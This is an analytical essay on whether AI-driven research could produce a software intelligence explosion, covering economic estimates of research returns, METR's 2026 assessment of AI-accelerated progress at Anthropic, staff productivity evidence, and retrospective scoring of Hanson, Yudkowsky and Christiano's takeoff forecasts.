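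The choice of which inputs to count can affect the estimate of *r* more than any statistical error. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. He divides this by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year, and gets an *r* of 1.07. If he included computing power for experiments, as Ho and Whitfill do, *r* would be 0.8. If he counted research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grows by only about 23 per cent a year, *r* would be about 4.4. Better statistical methods can't settle which figure is right, because each figure rests on a different assumption about which inputs produced the progress.

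Ho and Whitfill also calculate what happens if labour can only partly make up for a shortage of computing power (σ = 1). If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, an increase in labour alone counts for a third as much. The estimates of 1.89 and 0.96 fall to 0.63 and 0.32, and the central estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning also fall below 1. For progress to accelerate, the original *r* has to exceed 2.4 if computing power's share of spending is 59 per cent, the low end of their range, and 4 if it is 75 per cent, the high end.

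Forecasters who need a single value have responded by using wide ranges. In Tadepalli's comparison, Eth and Davidson use a range of 1 to 4, and Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. If λ is 1, the second range includes both accelerating and slowing progress. Each doubling of software quality takes about 61 per cent as long as the last at the top of the range, and almost three times as long at the bottom.

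### How fast algorithms improve

Efficiency growth is no easier to measure than research input. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how much less computing power AI needs each year to reach the same performance:

| What the estimate measures | Annual gain | Confidence interval | *r* with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | 1.36 |
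| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | None reported | 0.10 |

The top row measures the right quantity, but it comes from a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025 and is inferred from prices, with an allowance for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest equally among the other three. His *r* is 1.07. It would fall to 0.92 if he weighted all four equally, and rise to 1.24 if he left out the bottom row and split its weight between the other two training estimates. Whether his central estimate is above 1 therefore depends largely on how much one trusts the study in the bottom row.

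In that study, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest models. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Such an innovation might save a tenth of the computing power in a small model and nine-tenths in a huge one. A company still using its 2012 computers would have gained very little from such innovations.

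So part of what other studies count as better software may be due to the growth of hardware, and this part would stop growing if the hardware did. But software on a fixed number of chips could still improve by more than 9 per cent a year, because AI companies already have huge amounts of computing power and a new innovation could deliver its large-scale benefit immediately. The bottom row is therefore probably too pessimistic about a software intelligence explosion, and the rows above it may be too optimistic.

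AI prices have fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, but this reflects cheaper hardware, changes in what companies charge, and extra training as well as better algorithms. A company can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using ten to a hundred times as much computing power to train it, but it can't keep doing this with a fixed number of chips. If an AI workforce grew only through better algorithms, at a steady 3.2-fold a year, it would take about four years to grow a hundredfold, compared with eight months to two years if it grew as fast as prices have fallen.

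The rate of algorithmic progress is even less certain. A study of time horizons by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker uses a central estimate of about 3.6-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from twofold to 37-fold. Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis found that this rate was the most valuable quantity to learn.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. If the price of computing power halves relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute computing power for labour should buy much more computing power per employee. The company would buy about six times as much per employee if σ were 2.58, and the same amount as before if σ were 0. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024.

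These are the estimates behind their two opposite answers:

| Input that labour might replace | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Implication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computing power for research | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour is a good substitute |
| Experiments near the scale of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour is hardly a substitute at all |

The second estimate is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were exactly 0, a company that hired a million extra researchers without running more large experiments would not progress any faster.

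The answers differ depending on whether the input is computing power or experiments close to the scale of the largest models. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. If the input is computing power, this looks like substitution, since companies bought more of what had become cheap. But the largest models were also growing, so the price of an experiment close to their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which they would not have done if they could easily have used researchers instead.

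Which explanation is right depends on whether researchers need to run experiments near the scale of the largest models, and we can't tell this from the prices. One statistical argument supports the second version. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, but doing so changed the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10.

But the second version has worse data. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, every company could run the same number of large experiments every year, so the model estimates how well labour replaces an input whose quantity never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio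 varied much. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.

Even if σ is 0 for large experiments, researchers could get around the bottleneck by running smaller ones. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training runs, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that this factor stays fixed in their conditions for an explosion. If AIs doing research became steadily better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, the effective number of experiments could grow without new chips.

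Models that divide research into tasks also need a value for σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated it for AI research. He uses 0.61, taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. The values in such models come from studies of how labour and machinery replace each other in the economy as a whole.

### Experiments that would separate labour from computing power

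Since the historical data can't settle these questions, Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. An AI company could randomly give some research teams more computing power than others and compare how many useful algorithms they find. In the production function with equal weights, each value of σ predicts a different change in research effort:

| Change to the team | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
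| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of the computing power, same staff | 0.10 times | 0.18 times | 0.32 times | 0.46 times |
| Ten times the staff, same computing power | No change | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |

Someone who expects a shortage of computing power to hold back an explosion should predict a result near the left of the table, and someone who expects labour to get around the shortage should predict one near the right. The slowdown from cutting computing power alone depends on λ and the weights as well as on σ, so the company would need further tests to find σ. It could isolate λ by cutting staff and computing power together. If a team with half of both made progress half as fast, λ would be 1. If it made progress 71 per cent as fast, λ would be 0.5. Changing each input separately would then help to determine the weights and σ.

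A team with little computing power might find many algorithms that work only in small models. Ho and Whitfill therefore also suggest testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. If most still work, large experiments are less necessary, and the first of Whitfill and Wu's two versions becomes more plausible. If most fail, the second version becomes more plausible. The decisive tests would have to be as large as the largest training runs, so only a few companies could afford them.

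A third proposal is to find out how much software progress comes from better training data. Ho and Whitfill think a large share would make an explosion less likely. But AI systems could also improve data, for instance by filtering out errors or writing new problems, so this result would be harder to interpret than a direct measurement of σ.

### When people did the research

The historical estimates come from years when people did almost all AI research and computing power was growing quickly. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. They consider 2024 a borderline case, but their results are similar when they exclude that year. Epoch AI points out that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

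A historical *r* above 1 predicts a software intelligence explosion only if AI researchers could keep finding improvements without the extra hardware that human researchers had, but sceptics deny that they could. Whitfill and Wu's low σ rules out an explosion only if AI researchers would need large experiments as much as people do, and those who expect an explosion deny that they would.

Data from partly automated research would be more relevant, but research input is harder to measure when AI does some of the work. Suppose a company's software efficiency doubles twice while its staff doubles once. From staff numbers alone, *r* appears to be 2. But if AI has also doubled what each researcher gets done, total research labour has doubled twice, and *r* is only 1. The more AI contributes, the more an estimate based on staff numbers will overstate *r*, unless it is adjusted for the AI's work.

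## What has been observed inside AI laboratories

AI companies hold the best data on partly automated research, and outsiders had seen little of it before late 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

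### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR the test scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code, and figures for its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, according to the extracts on the blog thezvi. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to and free use of their models. In return for the access it gave METR, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

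The main evidence that remains public is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR as saying that the company appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before.

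The public models alone show less acceleration. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, gave a figure of 1.7. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The confidence interval covers the statistical uncertainty in the trend but not the chance that the index itself is misleading. METR therefore makes a less precise overall judgement that the pace has about doubled, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. In its report, published in German by uncutnews as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and because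 Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25 per cent higher than METR's baseline, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates have recently risen further and the AECI has sometimes understated how quickly AI's practical effects were growing.

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that nearly every version still gave a figure of about two. The strongest objection she has seen is Toby Ord's. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After adjusting for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

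Both readings can fit a single year's scores. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and has just risen by 19. Either the annual rate is now 19 points, or it is 14 and a larger model added a one-time gain of five. If Anthropic doesn't make another leap in size, the next year's rise would help to separate the two readings, since it should be 19 points in the first case and 14 in the second. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. He may be right, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

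Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. If the best models elsewhere gain 10 points in a year, a company that starts five points behind and draws level that year gains 15 points, even though the frontier is moving no faster. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, Ramez Naam compared Mythos with other companies' models and found that Anthropic's models had gone from well below OpenAI's to slightly ahead. METR accepts that the acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, but offers another explanation, that other developers had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data to try to settle the question. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced of it.

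Anthropic's redactions are a more serious problem than any of these objections. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, they cover the estimates of acceleration in training, the division of progress between computing power, data and algorithms, the forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. These are largely the quantities that the growth models need. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might help others to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on a well-informed witness's judgement instead of a measurement that others can repeat. METR's researchers disagreed about how to fit the evidence together.

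### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. An index that rises 1.9 times as fast as before has gained 0.9 on its old rate, so AI's contribution raises the pace to:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The acceleration attributable to AI is therefore about 1.7. The ends of METR's confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4, and Ord's reading of the scores gives about 1.3. If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, the central figure would be about 1.45.

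METR reached its 80 per cent figure partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. It thinks a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. The interviews also provided evidence for AI as an explanation. One researcher told METR that people were finding promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Researchers described Claude mainly as an assistant, but saw early signs of it contributing independently to several parts of training.

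The timing fits less well than it first appears. The scores begin to rise faster around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But training a model takes months, and the research that goes into it takes longer, so better tools should show up in the scores of later models. METR allows for this by saying that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic went further in its technical document for Mythos. After interviewing the people behind the model's advances, it said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research done without significant help from AI. If that is right, the case for AI as the main cause depends mostly on the models that followed Mythos, about which the public knows little.

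Anthropic's statements changed quickly over these months. In its August risk report, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because its models had begun to get nearly everything right on its most concrete tests. After comparing the public report with a private version and other internal data, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's private figures showed that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish this from a doubling.

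In a 5 November post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". Five days later the company told investors that it had met its acceleration threshold. The threshold doesn't require AI alone to have doubled the pace, so Anthropic could have met it even if AI alone had increased the pace by a factor of 1.7.

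### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't produce equally large gains for the company.

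METR had good reason to be cautious. In its randomised trial in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent. But they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

The AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps now. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI accelerates developers. By then the experiment was harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If they leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial will understate how much AI helps.

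The first trial shows that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect on their own work, even right after doing it. It can't show that a large reported gain is really a small one. The developers overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of that size would only reduce the factor of 12 reported by Anthropic's staff to 8. There is no reason to expect the same error, though, since the people, tools and questions were all different.

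Survey estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on whether the question asks about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold increase in speed but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to make twenty charts in an hour instead of two days, but if she would have made only three of them by hand, she has not gained two days of useful work. Participants estimated that their work was 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

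Also in May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to the review, Anthropic relied partly on non-public evidence, including a survey of how its staff used the models, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR thought the survey results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. It also criticised the argument for leaving out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

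Anthropic used that survey to argue that the risk was low. Eight months later, people cited its Slack polls as a sign that the company was close to automating its research. The polls have similar weaknesses to the survey, so anyone who dismissed the survey has reason to be wary of the polls.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter way to interpret such figures. A fourfold gain should mean that Anthropic values AI assistance as much as it would value having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. That includes time spent in meetings and thinking, which AI may hardly speed up. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was already worth that much to the company. Employees who report a fourfold gain may be thinking only of times when Claude wrote code for them.

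### More code and more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2021 to 2024. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Coding is also only one part of research. Suppose that before AI, a researcher spent half their time coding and the other half choosing and interpreting experiments. If each project needs a fixed amount of both kinds of work, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects and the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase in code would mean that people were writing a lot of code they did not need, or that AI had also sped up the other half of the work.

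Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase in code is still informative, because if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, people must be getting some value from so much of it. He tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. A simple version of the argument treats coding and other work as partial substitutes (σ = 1) with equal weight. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If half of all the code is now padding, so that useful code has risen only fourfold, output doubles. If coding was originally only a quarter of the work, the eightfold increase multiplies output by about 1.7.

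A commenter on Kwa's note reported that AI let their team test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. If the best ideas were always tested anyway, the extra tests are of worse ideas, and a model in which every test has equal value will overstate the gain.

Even a correct figure for labour uplift has to be converted into overall progress. Cotra's simplest model, in which algorithms supplied half of past progress and their pace rises with the square root of labour, gives these results:

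| Evidence | Labour uplift | Implied overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's survey of the value of work, March 2026 (top of the range) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Calculation from lines of code, second quarter of 2026 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic staff figure that Redwood Research doubted | 4 | 1.5 |
| METR's assessment of AI's contribution, October 2026 | about 6, working backwards | 1.7 |
| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |

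The polls and METR's assessment disagree less than they appear to. METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Better AI models may explain some of the rise from the top of the table to the bottom. But the agreement depends on the model's square root, which is a convenient assumption. If labour counted for only a quarter of algorithmic progress, a twelvefold uplift would multiply the overall pace by about 1.4.

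### Short tasks and large gains

Naam reaches a much less dramatic conclusion from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks. AI achieves 80 per cent success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI first published monthly figures in September 2026, covering January to July, and extended the series in November. Naam finds that the length of task AI could complete grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have under the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's benchmark trend.

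AI that can reliably do only such short tasks can still speed up research a lot. Suppose a researcher's work consists of ten-minute tasks, and her AI system can't reliably do anything longer. She spends two minutes explaining each task to the AI and checking the result. When the AI fails, which happens one time in five, she does the task herself. Each task then takes her four minutes on average, so she works two and a half times as fast. METR likewise heard that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

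Naam's stronger evidence is the rate of growth. A hundredfold gap between benchmarks and real work is about seven doublings. If the length of real tasks AI can complete doubled every three months, the gap would close in under two years, but if it doubled once a year, closing the gap would take nearly seven. Slow growth on real tasks would suggest that the benchmarks, and therefore the AECI, overstate how quickly AI is becoming useful for research. It would also be consistent with METR's warning that it doesn't know how far the acceleration extends beyond well-specified tasks.

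The series has its own bias, however, because researchers give improved models harder and vaguer work. A new model's success rate on the tasks they choose can stay level even though it would do much better on last spring's tasks. OpenAI could correct for this by keeping a sample of old tasks and trying each new model on them. The data also come from OpenAI, so they can't show that Anthropic has not accelerated. Naam points out that Anthropic has published less detail about its research than OpenAI has.

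Anthropic publishes a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades its research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4 AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

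The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If people no longer had to spend any time on 26 per cent of their work, and nothing else changed, they would finish all of it about 1.35 times as fast. The share can also rise abruptly even when AI improves smoothly, because work that AI could almost lead in February isn't counted until AI leads it. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

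METR tried to measure research ability directly by comparing the costs of AI and human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two through 82 improvements. Each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 found improvements of about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

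This test is closer to AI research than an exam is, and the result is modest. But the models worked without human help, and they started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so few easy gains were left. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the same models could speed up a researcher who chose the ideas.

### More money, more chips

Anthropic has also been spending much more. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't determine how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute only partly counters this explanation, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without increasing its spending on training runs any faster.

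Rising revenue makes this explanation more plausible because it pays for more computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth in the total can accelerate even if no single company's growth does, because Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic's share of the total keeps rising.

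The two explanations overlap, so it is hard to tell how much each one accounts for. If Anthropic increases its spending on using Claude for research tenfold, an economist may count that as a larger input and METR as more use of AI, and both would be correct. When the company spends revenue from AI on chips, that is also a kind of feedback, but it is slower than feedback from better software because it depends on customers and factories.

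To separate the explanations, we would need to know what would have happened to Anthropic with the same budget and no AI assistance, which nobody has observed. I would give METR's 80 per cent more weight than an estimate from public spending figures, because the people who produced it saw the internal data, but it is still a guess about a hypothetical case.

### When acceleration sustains itself

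If METR is right that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, then the feedback loop exists, because AI systems are helping to build better AI systems sooner. That doesn't show that the loop could keep accelerating progress without more staff or computing power. In the simplest growth model, it could do so only if *r* is above 1.

The acceleration can look the same whether *r* is above or below 1, as long as AI is still taking over work from people. Suppose ideas get harder to find at the same rate (β = 1) at two companies. At the first, λ is 0.8, so *r* is 0.8. Each time its software doubles in quality, research effort rises fourfold, because the company can run more AI researchers and because AI takes over more of the tasks. At the second, *r* is 1.2, but AI takes over tasks more slowly, so each doubling raises effort only about 2.5-fold. After the fourth doubling, AI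 does all the research at both companies, and effort then rises only in proportion to software quality.

| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if *r* = 0.8 | Months needed if *r* = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Third | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Fourth (AI now does all the research) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Fifth | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Sixth | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Eighth | 6.0 | 2.0 |

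The two companies have identical records through the fourth doubling. By then each has more than tripled its pace, and someone who saw only those records might reasonably predict an explosion at both. Progress at the first company then begins to slow, because its speed came from a series of one-off gains from automation and it has run out of tasks to automate.

Anthropic says that automation is still spreading through its research. The share that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, and we would expect a temporary boost to be strongest during such a period. We therefore can't tell from METR's figure of 1.9 which of the two cases holds. In September 2026, before METR published, Cunningham and co-authors had judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. METR's result is compatible with that judgement, even though it surprised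 many forecasters.

Anthropic's computing power has also kept growing. If that growth accounted for half of the company's old pace of progress and still adds the same amount, it contributes 0.5 of the present 1.9 times the old pace, and everything else contributes 1.4. If Anthropic stopped buying chips, its progress might at first slow to about 1.4 times the old pace. Its later pace would depend on whether better software continued to make up for new ideas getting harder to find, which we can't determine from the present figures.

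METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This finding is more relevant to the short term than to *r*, because progress can slow without any particular obstacle. The first company in the table meets none, and its progress slows only because each improvement is slightly harder to find than the last. METR is not confident in the finding, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived.

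A temporary acceleration could still be harmful. The first company in the table completes its second, third and fourth doublings in less than a year and a half, and even its eighth takes half as long as its first. People checking whether each new model was safe would have much less time, whatever *r* turned out to be.

### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

The clearest evidence would come from any area of research where AI's share of the work has stopped rising. If AI already writes nearly all of the code for some part of training, Anthropic could check whether progress there is still speeding up. Further acceleration without more staff or chips would suggest that better AI was making up for new ideas getting harder to find. If the pace had levelled off or fallen, the earlier speed-up probably came from handing work to AI. This test would cover only one area of research, but Anthropic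 could run it before AI had automated everything.

A company could also measure how much each model helps with the next round of research. It could randomly assign Model 2, Model 3 or Model 4 to comparable teams, give the teams similar problems, and compare how much they improve training efficiency. If each model adds more than the one before, even when the problems get harder at the usual rate, the loop is getting stronger. The company should score the algorithms that teams produce rather than ask the teams how productive they felt, because METR's trial found a large difference between perceived and actual speed.

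Any estimate of *r* now has to count the AI's labour too. Anthropic tracks what it spends on AI agents, and METR has seen the figures. If Anthropic published them along with the separate gains from algorithms and from computing power, others could estimate *r* for partly automated research. Anthropic redacted those figures, among others.

Generation time is the time from when a model starts to help with research to when the company finishes the first model that benefited from its help. Only Anthropic knows how long this takes for its own models. It finished training its three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, but these gaps don't establish that a round of self-improvement takes only five or six weeks, because a company can train several models in parallel.

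METR is now better placed to collect such series. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This arrangement is separate from the eleven-week assessment and has less restrictive terms. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

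## How forecasts have been scored and revised

METR's findings surprised many forecasters. A surprise like this can show which assumption behind a forecast was wrong, but only if the forecaster wrote down a definite prediction. The exchanges between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2008 to 2013 fill about 700 pages but contain few predictions that anyone can check.

### Who was right in 2008

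In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong went back over the debate and argued about who had predicted better. The clearest disagreements were about how people would build AI, and only indirectly about takeoff speed:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is typing in knowledge by hand a promising route to AI? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, brain emulation or AI? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
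| Can AI projects use what each other's systems have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | Hardly | Hanson, with objections |
| Do better algorithms spread from one system to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress need huge computing power? | Largely | No, a few deep insights matter more | Hanson, with objections |

The first question was about Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts such as "Bob works as an engineer" into an enormous database. Hanson was impressed by its size and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky suggested replacing all the English words in the database with meaningless symbols and seeing what knowledge remained. He thought there would be a little about numbers and nothing about the real world. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. Language models later learned far more from ordinary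 text, without Cyc. Brain emulation also remains distant, but both men were so unsure about dates that this is weaker evidence about who was right.

Hanson's forecast about whether AI systems would share improvements has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson argued that new technologies usually start with many different designs and then converge on a few. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the system that made them, because the designs shown at AI conferences were incompatible. Most leading AI systems now use one design, the transformer, so a better way of training transformers can help with text, speech and images.

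Whether AI systems can share what they have learned is less clear. Developers often adapt one another's trained models, but companies still train most of their leading models from scratch. There is no simple way to combine what two separately trained models have learned, and averaging their weights usually works only if both started from the same partly trained model. Some LessWrong users therefore judged that Yudkowsky was right on this point.

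The dispute about computing power matters most for takeoff. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person. Hanson expected progress when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods "more vigorously", which describes well what happened to neural networks after 2012. Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he was talking about what is possible with the right program. Today's research papers might have helped researchers in 2008 more than today's chips would have. Yudkowsky has attributed the need for so much computing power to the limits of human researchers. Even if he is right, a forecast of what people will build has to take those limits into account. He has since conceded that he overlooked how far companies could get by using thousands of specialised chips.

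Two other questions are too vague to score. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most accumulated human knowledge, and in 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero as support because it reached a superhuman level at Go without studying human games. Language models are evidence against this view, because they depend on human writing. Yudkowsky has also said that the debate supports his view of how well simple designs generalise. In the published text, he claimed that only a few insights separate AI from human ability, but a machine built on a few insights can still be complicated, as rockets are.

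Hanson is slightly ahead on points, but the count depends on how one divides up the questions. Asking which conclusions relied on the failed predictions is more informative. Yudkowsky's scenario of a small project suddenly overtaking the world required modest hardware and improvements that didn't spread, and it now looks much less likely. His argument that AI could speed up AI research still stands because it requires neither.

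Hanson was wrong about Cyc and emulation, which required judgements about AI technology, but right about convergence, which he had inferred from the history of other industries. This supports his advice to rely on patterns that have worked elsewhere, though only for questions those patterns cover.

### What an Olympiad medal can prove

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano made more effort to find a question they disagreed on. In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16 per cent, and Christiano 8 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two systems reached that standard in July 2025.

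A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view over another. It is the probability of the result on the first view divided by its probability on the second:

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

To update, one multiplies the old odds by this ratio. Someone who considered the two men equally likely to be the better guide should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Someone who gave Yudkowsky a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. If no system had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 divided by 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is almost no evidence.

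Even the ratio of 2 applies to the two men's probabilities and not directly to their theories of takeoff. Christiano's claim that weaker versions of a technology come first does not imply a figure of 8 per cent for this contest. A gradualist who expected laboratories to invest heavily in mathematics might have said 14 per cent, which would reduce the ratio to about 1.1. Progress towards gold also looked fairly gradual, since Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard the year before.

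The wording of the question also mattered. Christiano had first considered whether an AI would solve the hardest problem in the contest, and gave that a 4 per cent chance. Both winning systems failed on problem six, so he would have come out slightly ahead on that version of the bet.

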